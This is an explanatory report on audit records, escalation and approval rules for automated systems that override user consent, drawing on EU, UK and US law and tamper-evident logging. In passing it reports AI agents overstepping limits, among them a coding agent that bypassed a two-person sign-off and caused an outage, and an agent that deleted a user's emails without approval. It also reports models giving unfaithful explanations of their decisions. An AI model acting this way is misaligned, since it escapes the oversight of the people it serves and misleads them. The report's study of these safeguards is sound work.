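# Audit records and escalation procedures as safeguards when an automated system overrides user consent

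## What counts as overriding consent, and what the safeguards are

Computer systems that hold people's records, conversations or devices normally act on them with the permission of the person concerned. Some also provide a way to act without it in exceptional cases. A doctor may be able to open a file that the patient has locked, and the company behind a chatbot may pass a private conversation to the police. As a safeguard, the system usually records the act, somebody checks the record later, and serious or doubtful cases go to a person with more authority. It is an open question whether these procedures confine overrides to exceptional cases. Most of the evidence concerns staff using logged computer systems, and little concerns software that acts by itself.

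### Consent, refusal and override

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes consent as a transaction in which one agent agrees to let another do something to her, under a particular description of that act. A patient who agrees to a cancer examination has not agreed to whatever else the doctor might find useful. Consent is valid only if the patient is informed, free and capable of deciding, but a refusal often stands even when these conditions are not met. For example, medical practice forbids forcing a safe operation on a man who refuses it because he has misunderstood a fact, even if there is no time to correct him. The entry is about medicine, but if this asymmetry also applies to privacy settings, a company cannot dismiss a user's refusal just because she never read the help page.

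A person or system overrides consent by acting when the affected person has refused the action or set a control against it, or when nobody has asked her and asking is the norm. The clearest examples come from medicine. *Sharing information about domestic violence and abuse in healthcare* quotes 2014 guidance from the British Medical Association that allows doctors to override a competent adult's refusal when a third party, such as a child, needs protection. The guidance treats the decision as harder when the only person at risk is the adult who refused.

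An action that nobody asked about is harder to spot. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants supervised a software agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the day's stated goals. For example, the agent phoned the airport, though the task didn't include a call, and read bank activity to help with a travel budget.

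If a user has named a relative for the assistant to alert in a crisis, the alert does not override consent, because the user agreed to it in advance. But advance agreement has limits. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that one instruction to an agent can trigger a series of smaller actions across several services, and agreeing to a restaurant booking does not obviously cover everything each service then receives. Other actions never needed consent. *Should we Relax Abortion Reporting Requirements in Great Britain?* notes that few people would call it a breach when health staff share a patient's details to treat her, because patients can reasonably expect such sharing.

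Acting without consent counts as an override even in an emergency when nobody can ask. Defenders of treating an unconscious patient often appeal to presumed consent, meaning that she would have agreed, but critics call this a fiction. Opening her locked record is an override because nobody asked her, though it is probably easy to justify.

The difficult case is a user who accepted terms that allow disclosure but later switched sharing off. A signed agreement to buy a car remains binding after a change of mind, whereas a patient can normally withdraw permission for treatment. Private conversation seems closer to medicine, and it is sensible to follow the later, more specific refusal. Disclosure would then count as overriding consent, though it might still be justified.

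Here, "override" covers only an automated system's action against the affected person's choice. Much writing on automation uses the word for the reverse, a person overruling a machine. For example, Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, proposes powers for engineers, city officials and a civic board to halt automated traffic signals, heating and power cuts.

### Who decides

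An override can happen in three ways. The system may act alone, with no person deciding the individual case. It may flag the case for a person, who then decides. Or a person may decide from the start, and the system carries out and records the decision.

The phrase "human in the loop" does not make clear which of these an organisation is running. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) observes that in many systems with that label, the human makes the decision and the AI only supplies analysis. It would reserve the label for systems in which the AI drives decisions and people step in selectively. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) calls a person "on the loop" when the process produces its decision by default and she can only stop or alter it, so the system acts alone if she does nothing.

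Researchers have the most evidence on cases where a person decides and the system keeps the record, because they can count and compare the entries that hospital staff and police officers leave under their own names over years. They have the least on cases where the system acts alone. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected 695 documented failures of AI agents in their dealings with people. They could not reliably code what approvals each agent needed or how far its permissions reached, because incident reports rarely give those details consistently. The collection also includes only failures, whatever rules the agents were under, so it is a poor guide to how often agents use a permitted exception properly.

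In *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework*, Muslim and Grégoire (2026) describe a licensed automatic override for hospitals that combines human and machine decisions. A clinician requests emergency access. Software then infers the type of emergency from readings such as heart rate and blood oxygen, and a fixed table determines which categories of record may open for that type. Muslim and Grégoire deliberately excluded the patient's recorded choices from this process so that a refusal cannot block urgent care. The system logs each use of the resulting access token. They tested the design in a simulation with synthetic records and found that most irrelevant material stayed closed. The simulation could not show how often tired clinicians would request emergency access unnecessarily.

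### An invented case

Suppose a woman called Marta uses a general-purpose assistant and has refused any sharing of her conversations. One Tuesday she writes that she has bought petrol and will burn down her former landlord's house on Friday night. The company's published rule permits a report to the police only for a serious and imminent threat to an identifiable person. Software flags her message, and a person decides whether to report it. In *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) similarly divide the path of real chatbot referrals into conversation, detection, review, referral and later use.

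The first step is the trigger, when software scans the conversation and flags the message because it appears to fit the conditions in the rule. Setting those conditions beforehand guards against reacting to anything that merely sounds alarming. Marta may be writing a crime novel or letting off steam. If so, the flag is a false alarm, meaning that the system flagged an emergency where there was none.

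A reviewer, Jonas, now reads the message together with the exchanges around it. To go further, he must enter a written justification, stored with the log entry, that identifies the condition and the words of Marta's that satisfy it. This requirement is meant to stop people from deciding on a hunch or composing reasons later to suit the outcome. If the case is very urgent, the rules may let him enter the justification just after acting, but writing it beforehand is better because he does not yet know the outcome.

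Jonas cannot send anything on his own. Escalation means passing a decision or a doubtful case to a person or body with more authority, in this case a duty manager. She gives or withholds prior approval, which is permission from a second person or body before the override takes effect. This step is meant to catch one reviewer's error or grudge. Doctors face a comparable step when a patient will not let them warn relatives about an inherited disease. *Cascade counselling and testing. Recommendations of the European Society of Human Genetics* advises them, in complex situations, to seek consensus among colleagues or the advice of an ethics committee instead of deciding alone. *Pediatric Ethics Guidelines for Hereditary Medullary Thyroid Cancer* recommends that the doctor first ask the patient's permission and, if the patient refuses, obtain an ethics consultation, explore the patient's reasons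 and offer to warn the relatives without identifying the patient.

Because approval takes time, the rules might have allowed after-the-fact approval had Marta written "tonight". Jonas would then act at once, seek permission within a fixed period, and reverse the action where possible if the manager refused. This may work well enough for a device that the system has locked, since somebody can unlock it. It protects Marta very little after a referral to the police, because nobody can make them forget a conversation. The approval requirement must also bind the software in practice. Wang and colleagues cite an Amazon coding agent that inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a two-person sign-off and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours.

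After the manager agrees, the company sends the police the threatening passage and the details they need to find Marta and warn the landlord, but not eight months of messages about her divorce. Cheon and colleagues argue that a referral is justified only if it is limited in this way, since the full conversation exposes private matters unrelated to the danger.

At the same moment, the system adds an entry to its audit log recording who or what acted, on whose data or device, when, and on what ground. The log guards against overrides that leave no trace only if it is complete, meaning that every override appears in it. If Jonas can paste the passage into a private email without creating an entry, the log is incomplete, even if its existing entries are well protected against alteration.

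The record should also include Marta's refusal. Without it, nobody can later establish that there was a refusal to override. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) discusses an agent that purged a user's emails after, by her account, losing her instruction to wait for approval. If the surrounding software had stored her consent as structured data and the deletions had gone through a structured command, a checker could have identified each deletion as a violation. However, according to the same paper, a record that a user approved an exact command does not show which files she expected it to delete.

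Once the danger has passed, the company tells Marta what it sent, to whom and why. Otherwise she may never learn of the override, even though she has the most reason to dispute it. Some delay is legitimate, because telling her on Wednesday could defeat the purpose of the referral. Cheon and colleagues read the public documents of six large American AI companies in October 2026 and found no promise to notify users after a referral of this kind.

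Some weeks later, an auditor who had no part in the decision reviews the logged override against the conditions that permit it. She asks whether the facts that Jonas and the manager had on Tuesday met the rule, regardless of what happened on Friday. This review guards against drift, in which the standard slips even though each referral looks much like the one before.

If the referral broke the rule, a sanction should follow, perhaps a reprimand for Jonas or the loss of his access. The threat of a sanction gives people a reason to take the earlier steps seriously. If the system had acted alone, there would be no individual to reprimand, so the sanction would have to fall on the company or take the form of tighter limits on the software.

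Many organisations have a simpler version of this called break-glass access, which lets a user bypass access controls in an emergency and records that she did so. Hospitals use it for patient files, and administrators use it on computer networks, where they usually bypass the organisation's own controls rather than a patient's or customer's. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) recommends that several people approve each use and that the security team receive an immediate alert. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), a design for limiting what AI agents can change in computer infrastructure, withholds the emergency credentials from the agents, so only a certified human operator can use break-glass access.

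### What the record is for

Organisations keep records of overrides to deter misuse, to detect it, and to give the affected person a means of redress. The same log may serve one of these purposes well and another badly.

An audit log can deter someone from overriding consent only if they know about the log and expect someone to read it. It can deter an employee like Jonas because he could lose his job. When software acts alone, the log would have to work mainly by deterring the people who build and configure it, so it is doubtful that findings about staff carry over.

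Detecting misuse depends on reviewing the access logs. According to *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011), hospitals often preferred to leave access open and keep a log, hoping to catch misuse afterwards. The University of Michigan Health System collected over 4 million log records in one week. Hospitals commonly examined entries by hand after a complaint or monitored the files of prominent patients. The paper proposes using software to construct explanations for as many accesses as possible, so that people need to examine only the rest.

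To get redress, Marta has to learn of the entry and have somewhere to take a complaint. Punishing the person at fault does not compensate her. *Alerting relatives about heritable risks* explains that in British medicine, the General Medical Council can discipline a doctor who breaks its guidelines, while the courts can order compensation for a breach of confidentiality. Similarly, if a company dismisses Jonas for a bad referral that put a user in a cell overnight, it has not yet compensated that user.

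### Measuring casual overuse

Casual overuse means using an exceptional override out of convenience, habit or error when the case does not meet the stated conditions. Habit and convenience are hard to observe from outside, so a measure has to test whether the facts available at the time met those conditions. This is separate from whether the alarm was false. If Marta was quoting her novel and nothing in the conversation showed that, the referral met the conditions but was still a false alarm. If Jonas reports a vague grumble, that is casual overuse even if the police happen to find a petrol can.

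The most direct indicator is the share of overrides that met the conditions. Another is the trend in use, preferably relative to the number of users or flagged cases, since a raw count grows with the service. The share of overrides that were reviewed also matters because it limits what the other figures can show. If a service logs 40 overrides in a year, reviews 10 and finds 9 sound, then 90 per cent of the reviewed cases were sound, but the share among all 40 could be anywhere from 22.5 per cent (9 of 40) to 97.5 per cent (39 of 40). Choosing the ten at random would allow a better estimate, though still with a wide margin of error. If staff also made 20 unlogged referrals by private email, the lower limit would drop to 15 per cent (9 of 60).

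A low count alone therefore proves little. Six overrides a year may reflect restraint, but emergencies may have been rare, the log may have missed most of the traffic, or all six decisions may have been made casually. A rising count is ambiguous too, because real emergencies may have become more frequent.

A low count of overrides can also mean that people are failing to use the override when they should. Cheon and colleagues recall that OpenAI suspended an account over conversations about gun violence in 2025 without telling the police, and that the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, the following February. A log of overrides would not include such a case, so auditors can look for this failure only if the organisation also records the flagged cases in which somebody decided not to override. Stricter safeguards may make the failure more common, because each extra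 form or signature gives a busy reviewer a reason not to act.

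## What the law requires when a system acts without consent

Legislators, like the company behind Marta's assistant, must choose between requiring approval before an action and requiring it afterwards. Their statutes show how they meant the safeguards to work, but not whether police, companies and agencies follow them. Of the regimes below, only the British one has a long series of published counts. Most of the rules concern people who decide to use a computer system on somebody who has not agreed to it, and few concern software that acts alone.

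### Live face recognition by police in the EU

Real-time remote biometric identification compares people's faces or other bodily features with a database as they pass, without their involvement. It overrides their consent because nobody asks them for it. A police officer decides when to switch the system on, and the software does the matching.

Article 5 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification systems in publicly accessible spaces, with three exceptions. Police may use them to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use them to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also use them to look for suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The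 Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the exceptions as narrow, though the listed crimes range from murder and terrorism to armed robbery and environmental crime. The exceptions apply in a country only after its legislature passes a law allowing the use.

Suppose police in such a country want to scan faces at a railway station to find an abducted child. They must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. They must then send a reasoned request to a court, or to an independent administrative authority whose decision binds them. The court may agree only if objective evidence or clear indications show that the use is necessary and proportionate, and it must limit the use to the period, area and people strictly necessary. Even then, police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking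 for.

If the child disappears at ten on a Friday night, police may start scanning at once, provided that they request authorisation without undue delay and within 24 hours. *Recital 35*, part of the Act's preamble, reserves this route for cases in which it is "effectively and objectively impossible" to get authorisation first. Police must keep the use to the absolute minimum and explain why they could not ask earlier. Requiring an explanation helps prevent police from using this route for convenience, because forgetting to ask is not a valid reason. However, the 24-hour limit applies only to the police request. Article 5 sets no deadline for the court's decision, so the cameras could run all weekend if the court answered on Monday, unless national law required a quicker decision.

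If the court refuses, police must stop immediately and delete all the data, results and outputs. Deletion cannot reverse a search or an arrest that officers made on the Friday night, although Article 5 also forbids any decision with an adverse legal effect on a person that is based solely on the system's output. The text leaves unclear whether police must also delete the log entry showing that the scan took place. Keeping a bare entry would be sensible, because deleting it would erase the evidence of the override that the court rejected.

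Each time police use the system, they must also notify the national data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, which enforces the AI Act. Both authorities report to the Commission every year, including the number of requests the courts decided and the results. The Commission then publishes annual reports based on the combined figures. Article 5 does not require anyone to tell the people whose faces the system scanned.

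The ban and its exceptions have applied since 2 February 2025, but no EU-wide count of authorisations, urgent starts or refusals appears to be public yet. A low count would be hard to interpret, because some countries may not have passed a law allowing the use, and police elsewhere can identify people from recordings instead. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) stresses this distinction between live and retrospective identification. Under Article 26 of the Act, police who search recordings for a particular suspect will have 48 hours to request authorisation, but they will not need it to make an initial identification of a potential suspect from facts directly linked to the offence.

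### Logs, oversight and incident reports

The AI Act's record-keeping rules apply to systems it classes as high-risk, which include remote biometric identification and many other uses in policing, employment and credit. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to log events automatically throughout its life. For remote biometric identification, the log must include at least the start and end of each use, the database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

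This list leaves out the legal ground for the use and the written justification, so an auditor would have to match each entry with the court file to judge whether the use met its conditions. It also leaves out people who passed the camera without a match. That protects their privacy, but an auditor cannot tell from the log how many people the police scanned to find one match.

Articles 19 and 26 require the provider, which develops the system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Other laws may require longer or shorter periods. If a police force keeps logs for only the minimum, an official compiling an annual report in January may find that the previous spring's entries are gone.

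Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard or reverse its output and to stop it. The provider must also design the system so that they can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. For remote biometric identification, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. That is stricter than the procedure in Marta's case, where the duty manager could rely on what Jonas showed her. But national or EU lawmakers can waive separate verification for police, border and asylum systems if they consider it disproportionate, so the people most exposed to a wrongful arrest may lose the second check.

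Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health or property, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Providers normally have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, but only 10 for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Only an unjustified override can be an incident, and it will be reported only if somebody recognises the breach and the provider hears of it. Incident reports will therefore be a poor measure of casual overuse of overrides.

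Most of these duties do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, gives the new dates in *New application dates high risk AI system rules*: 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) lists law enforcement among the stand-alone uses. The EU did not roll back anything already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, so Article 5 still applies. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before those dates.

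As a result, the rule on authorising live face recognition came into force 34 months before the rule on what its log must contain. Article 25 of the EU's 2016 directive on police data partly fills the gap. It requires forces to log when staff consult or disclose personal data in automated systems, and those logs must make it possible to establish the justification, date and time. This is closer to a full audit log than the AI Act's list because it includes the reason.

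A general chatbot that scans conversations for threats, like Marta's assistant, is probably not on the AI Act's list of high-risk systems unless its company runs it on behalf of the police. If it isn't high-risk, the company's duties to log and justify a referral would come mainly from data protection law, alongside the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online hosts to report suspected threats to life.

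### Emergencies and automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, allows an organisation to use personal data without consent on several grounds. One, in Article 6, is that the use is necessary to protect the vital interests of the person concerned or of somebody else, meaning interests essential for life. The preamble adds that an organisation should in principle rely on another person's vital interests only when no other ground is manifestly available.

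For health data and other sensitive categories, Article 9 also requires that the person be physically or legally incapable of giving consent. A hospital can use this ground to open the file of an unconscious patient, but not of one who is awake and refuses. Under Australian law, emergency access to health records similarly depends on whether obtaining consent was unreasonable or impracticable. Marta is capable of consenting and has refused, so if the passage Jonas wants to send mentions her psychiatric treatment, the company needs a different ground for disclosing that part, such as a national law that permits disclosure in the public interest.

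Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. There is no exception for vital interests. A report to the police probably counts as a significant effect. If so, and software reported Marta without anyone reading the message, the threat to the landlord's life would not by itself satisfy Article 22. The company would need a law that authorised automated reports.

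If Jonas reads the message and decides, Article 22 should not apply, but his involvement must be real. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it when accepting or rejecting a customer. By the same reasoning, a company could not escape Article 22 by having a reviewer approve every flag in a few seconds.

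Neither article requires a log entry for each override. The GDPR requires organisations to keep a general register of their processing, listing purposes, types of data and types of recipient, and to be able to demonstrate that they comply. A company could fill in the register once and then refer 500 users to the police without updating it. For automated decisions under Article 22, the company must also tell people that such decisions take place and give them meaningful information about the logic, but this information describes the system and may not record individual acts.

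Where an organisation does keep an access log, the person whose data was accessed may be able to see part of it. In *Pankki S* (2023), a bank employee who was also a customer wanted to know which colleagues had consulted his data. The Court of Justice held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes of the consultations, but not normally to the names of the staff. Someone like Marta could discover an override this way if she thought to request the information.

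### Urgent warrants in the United Kingdom

The UK has applied after-the-fact approval to covert surveillance for years, and its oversight body publishes figures on the practice. The people under surveillance have not consented and usually do not know about it. Officials and judges decide each case, so the figures are evidence about people who use technical powers and offer little evidence about automated decisions.

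Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, a minister's warrant to intercept communications normally needs approval from a Judicial Commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, before it takes effect. In an urgent case the minister may issue the warrant first and must then inform a commissioner. The commissioner has until the end of the third working day after the day of issue to decide, so a warrant issued on a Friday can run until Wednesday without a judge's approval. Similar rules govern warrants for equipment interference (hacking into a phone or computer), though police chiefs can issue some of them.

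If the commissioner refuses, the warrant lapses and the agency must stop as soon as reasonably practicable. The commissioner may order the material destroyed or restrict its use, but the Act does not require destruction, whereas Article 5 of the AI Act does. Whatever the agency did before the refusal remains lawful. The person under surveillance has no part in the procedure, and the oversight commissioner informs people only of serious errors that caused them significant prejudice or harm, which are rare.

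The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) oversees these powers. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) records 3,058 interception warrants for 2024, of which 264 (8.6 per cent) were urgent. For equipment interference, 565 of 3,028 warrants (18.7 per cent) were urgent. Police used the urgent route for only nine of 203 authorisations of intrusive surveillance, such as planting a listening device in a home.

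Judicial Commissioners refused one interception warrant and eight equipment interference warrants that year. IPCO does not divide these refusals into urgent and ordinary cases, but even if all eight had been urgent, commissioners would have refused only about 1.4 per cent of the urgent equipment interference warrants. Such a low rate may mean that agencies use the urgent route carefully, or that commissioners seldom contradict a decision that officers have already acted on.

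However, the number of refusals alone understates how closely applications are scrutinised. Across all the powers, commissioners asked for clarification in 93 cases, and most of those applications then succeeded with more information or in a revised form. The pattern is clearer for communications data, meaning records of who contacted whom, when and from where. In 2024, IPCO's staff decided 320,539 applications for such data. They rejected 65 but sent back 29,129, about 9 per cent, most often because the applicant had not shown that the request was necessary. Sending back a weak request allows it to be improved before anybody's privacy suffers, whereas an urgent warrant is corrected after the surveillance has begun.

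It is difficult to tell whether use of the urgent route has grown, because the meaning of "urgent warrant" has changed. In July 2016, under the previous law, the Interception of Communications Commissioner (2016) reported about 80 urgent warrants among 3,059, roughly 2.5 per cent. He described them as exceptionally urgent, with examples such as a credible threat to life or a large drug handover within the next 24 hours. The urgent share in 2024 was more than three times as high, with almost the same total. But an urgent warrant used to be signed by a senior official on the minister's behalf, whereas it now skips a judge's prior approval, a step that the old law did not have. Because this approval takes time, more cases may now be too urgent to wait for it.

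Requests for communications data are a better sign of casual overuse. IPCO raised concerns about the growing number that public authorities graded "Priority 2", which is reserved for urgent operational needs. The increase was straining IPCO's resources. These requests still need approval, so misusing the grade does less harm than a needless urgent warrant. But the increase suggests that people call cases urgent more often when doing so gets them a faster answer, although real emergencies may also have increased.

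Complying with an order to destroy material also depends on knowing where every copy is. Martin (2026) reports in *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices* that GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, has lost track of thousands of memory sticks, discs and drives, according to IPCO's report for 2025. Some may hold data obtained under the Investigatory Powers Act. The report does not allege that any reached an adversary. But if a judge ordered the destruction of intercepted material that somebody had copied to one of those devices, GCHQ could not be sure it had complied.

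### Waivers for high-impact AI in the US government

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) sets rules for US federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI. The Office of Management and Budget, which supervises federal agencies for the president, issued the rules as memorandum M-25-21. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, monitor them, ensure suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal.

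An agency's chief AI officer may waive any of these requirements for a particular system. The officer must determine in writing, from a risk assessment of that system in its context, that meeting the requirement would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this responsibility, must certify every year that the waiver remains valid, and must report its scope, justification and evidence to OMB within 30 days. The agency also publishes a summary of each waiver and its justification, as far as the law and government policy allow, or states that it has no waivers.

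Such a waiver removes a safeguard from a system, possibly for every decision the system makes over several years, but does not itself override anyone's consent. One waiver of the appeal requirement might affect 12 people or 12 million, so the number of waivers is a poor measure of how often agencies act against people's wishes. Nobody outside the agency has to approve the waiver. OMB receives the report afterwards, and the memorandum sets out no procedure for OMB to reject the waiver. If the chief AI officer later revokes it, the requirement applies again from then on, but earlier decisions stand unless another rule reopens them.

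Some AI uses are exempt without a waiver. Pilot projects of limited scale and duration are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them, though people should be able to opt in and out where possible. The rules on high-impact AI do not bind the intelligence agencies, and the memorandum excludes national security systems.

A footnote in Vought addresses software that must act before a person can intervene, such as an automated safety mechanism that has to prevent harm immediately. Vought accepts that requiring human approval would be impracticable in such a case, but the agency must still decide what oversight and accountability are appropriate. The agency could log each activation and have someone review it the same day, though the footnote does not require this.

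### How the regimes compare

| Regime | Who approves | How fast | Who is told | What a refusal undoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, live face recognition | A court or independent authority | Before use; in urgent cases police must ask within 24 hours | Data protection and market surveillance authorities | Use stops; police delete data, results and outputs |
| GDPR, vital interests | Nobody outside the organisation | No approval stage | The person, through a privacy notice or on request | No refusal stage; a regulator may later order erasure |
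| UK, urgent interception warrant | A minister, then a Judicial Commissioner | By the end of the third working day after issue | The commissioner; normally not the target | The warrant lapses; the commissioner may order destruction |
| US, waiver for high-impact AI | The agency's own chief AI officer | Before the agency sets the requirement aside | OMB within 30 days; the public through a summary | No outside refusal; revocation affects later decisions only |

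The EU limits how long police may wait before asking for approval, while the UK limits how long the judge may take to answer. A rule with both limits would cap the total delay. It would suit a company that locks a user's device in an emergency, since every extra day matters to the user.

Both procedures also rely on the people who carried out the override to report it. A deadline for approval therefore protects people only if the system makes the record automatically and the officer cannot start the cameras without that record.

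## How records and escalation procedures are built

An automatic record has little use if it leaves out what a reviewer needs. The auditor reviewing Marta's case has to check the referral against the company's rule. By then, Jonas may have forgotten the details and the company may have replaced the software, so the auditor depends on what the system stored at the time.

### What an override record contains

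The entry for Marta's referral might look like this, with every value invented:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Entry number | 2 |
| Person and recorded choice | Marta's account number; all sharing refused since 3 March |
| Trigger | Message sent on Tuesday at 18:42 about burning down a former landlord's house on Friday night |
| Score and threshold | 0.93; the software flags messages at 0.80 or above |
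| System version | Threat classifier 4.2; reporting rule 7 |
| Written justification | Jonas, 19:05: serious and imminent threat to an identifiable person; Marta names the target and the night and has bought petrol |
| Approver | Duty manager, 19:20, before the action |
| Action | 19:26: sent police the passage, Marta's contact details and the landlord's name; withheld all other messages |
| Expiry | Approval covers one disclosure and lapses on Wednesday at 19:20 |
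| Notice | Nobody has told Marta yet; manager to decide on Monday at 09:00 |

The entry has to record Marta's setting as it stood on Tuesday evening. If it only linked to her current settings and she switched sharing on in December, the October referral would no longer look like an override.

The score comes from the classifier, the software that sorts messages into threatening and harmless, and it does not necessarily mean a 93 per cent chance of arson. It is hard to interpret without the threshold. Suppose the company lowers the threshold from 0.80 to 0.60 and referrals double. If each entry includes the score and the threshold, an auditor can count the referrals that scored below 0.80, which would not have reached Jonas under the old threshold. Otherwise she might mistake the change in settings for a rise in emergencies.

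The expiry stops one approval from becoming a standing permission. If the police come back in December for more of Marta's messages, Jonas needs a new decision. The notice field sets a date for somebody to check whether the company has told Marta, which it could otherwise easily forget to do.

### Reasons that the software writes itself

Jonas wrote the justification in Marta's entry. If the system had acted alone, the company might have filled that field with an explanation from the language model that flagged the message. Such an explanation can be fluent and specific without showing what caused the flag.

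*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on step-by-step reasoning in language models, describes experiments in which reordering the options of a multiple-choice question changed a model's answer. The model then gave a logical-sounding reason that didn't mention the order. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts cases in which models denied seeing a hint they had demonstrably used. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), earlier work found that the problem varies with the model and the task, and in one comparison, models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than others. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes what such tests prove, arguing that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

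Most of these experiments used test questions with planted hints, and none involved reporting a user to the police. But a reason written by the model is still weak evidence of what caused its decision, because it might omit the real cause. It might give the petrol as the cause when a mention of psychiatric treatment months earlier had pushed the score over the threshold.

An auditor can test this if the record includes the system version and the company has kept the input. *Position* (2026) describes changing the factors listed as decisive in a model's explanation and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the explanation implies. In Marta's case, the auditor could remove the mention of petrol from the message and run classifier 4.2 again. If the score stayed at 0.93, the mention of petrol was probably not decisive.

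She can still use a machine-written reason to decide whether the referral met the rule, because she can check for herself whether Marta named a target and a night. The reason is much less useful for finding out whether the software would have flagged the same words from a different user.

### Protecting entries against later changes

Someone with access to the log might alter it after a complaint. The usual way to detect such changes relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, a slightly different text gives an unrelated one, and, for a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code.

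In a hash chain, the system computes each entry's code from the entry itself and the code before it. Suppose the log has three entries: a locked account on Monday, Marta's referral on Tuesday and the disclosure of another user's location on Wednesday. A manager later changes "all sharing refused" to "sharing allowed" in entry 2, so that there no longer seems to have been an override. The codes here are invented and much shorter than real ones:

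| Entry | Code computed from | Original code | Code after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Account lock | Entry 1 and a fixed starting value | 4f1a | 4f1a |
| 2. Marta's referral | Entry 2 and the code of entry 1 | 9c07 | d3e8 |
| 3. Location disclosure | Entry 3 and the code of entry 2 | 61bb | 2a90 |

If the manager leaves 9c07 beside the edited entry, anyone who recomputes the code will see that it does not match. If he replaces it with d3e8, the code of entry 3 no longer matches. He can replace that code too, which makes the whole chain consistent again. Only someone who kept a copy of 61bb can detect the forgery, so a hash chain gives little protection against the company if no part of it is kept elsewhere.

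In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, Schneier and Kelsey protect a log with a secret key that changes with every entry. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere both know the first key. The logging machine uses the current key to compute an authentication code for an entry, then replaces the key with its hash and erases the old one. An intruder who takes over the logging machine on Thursday finds only the current key. The intruder can't reverse the hash to recover earlier keys, so can't alter an entry from Tuesday and forge a valid code for it. The trusted machine can compute every key from the first and will detect the change.

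Schneier and Kelsey set out the limits of this logging scheme. An intruder who takes control of the logging machine can still delete entries, and the trusted machine will discover the loss only when the two machines next communicate. The intruder can also make the logging machine write whatever he wants from then on. If the same company runs both machines, a manager with access to both can recompute everything, so a regulator or an outside auditor would be a better host for the trusted machine.

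The same design can limit who reads the log, which matters because an override log describes people at some of the worst moments of their lives. The logging machine encrypts each entry with a separate key, and the trusted machine can release only the keys for certain types of entry. An auditor reviewing police referrals would then not have to read entries about locked accounts.

Hash chains become cumbersome as logs grow. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach give the example of a log with 80 million events, where proving that a randomly chosen event is in the log might require 800 megabytes of data with a hash chain but needed only 3 kilobytes with their prototype. The prototype used a Merkle tree, in which the system hashes every entry, then hashes the resulting codes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single code, the root, remains.

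*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), a specification for public logs of website certificates, gives an example with seven entries. To prove that entry 4 is in the log, the operator supplies only three codes: the code of entry 3, the joint code of entries 1 and 2, and the joint code of entries 5 to 7. The auditor hashes entry 4 and combines the result with each of the three in turn. If she ends up with the published root, the log contains entry 4 exactly as she has it. Doubling the size of the log adds only about one code to the proof.

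The tree also makes it easy to check that earlier entries have not been changed. Suppose the auditor kept the root from when the log had four entries. That old root is the joint code of entries 1 to 4, so the operator need only supply the joint code of entries 5 to 7. The auditor combines the two, and the result equals the new root only if the first four entries are unchanged.

Both checks depend on people outside the company who keep old roots and compare them. A dishonest operator could keep two versions of the log, showing the regulator one in which Marta allowed sharing and her lawyer another in which she refused. Each version would pass every test on its own. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and leave the remedy outside their specification. In Crosby and Wallach's design, either the people who submit entries send each new root to several auditors at once, or the operator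 publishes it where everyone sees the same one. They assume that at least one auditor is incorruptible. An operator who knew that nobody would check a particular root could tamper with the entries it covers without being caught.

A company could send its daily root to the data protection authority and a privacy group with almost no risk to Marta's privacy, since the root alone does not reveal her name or her message.

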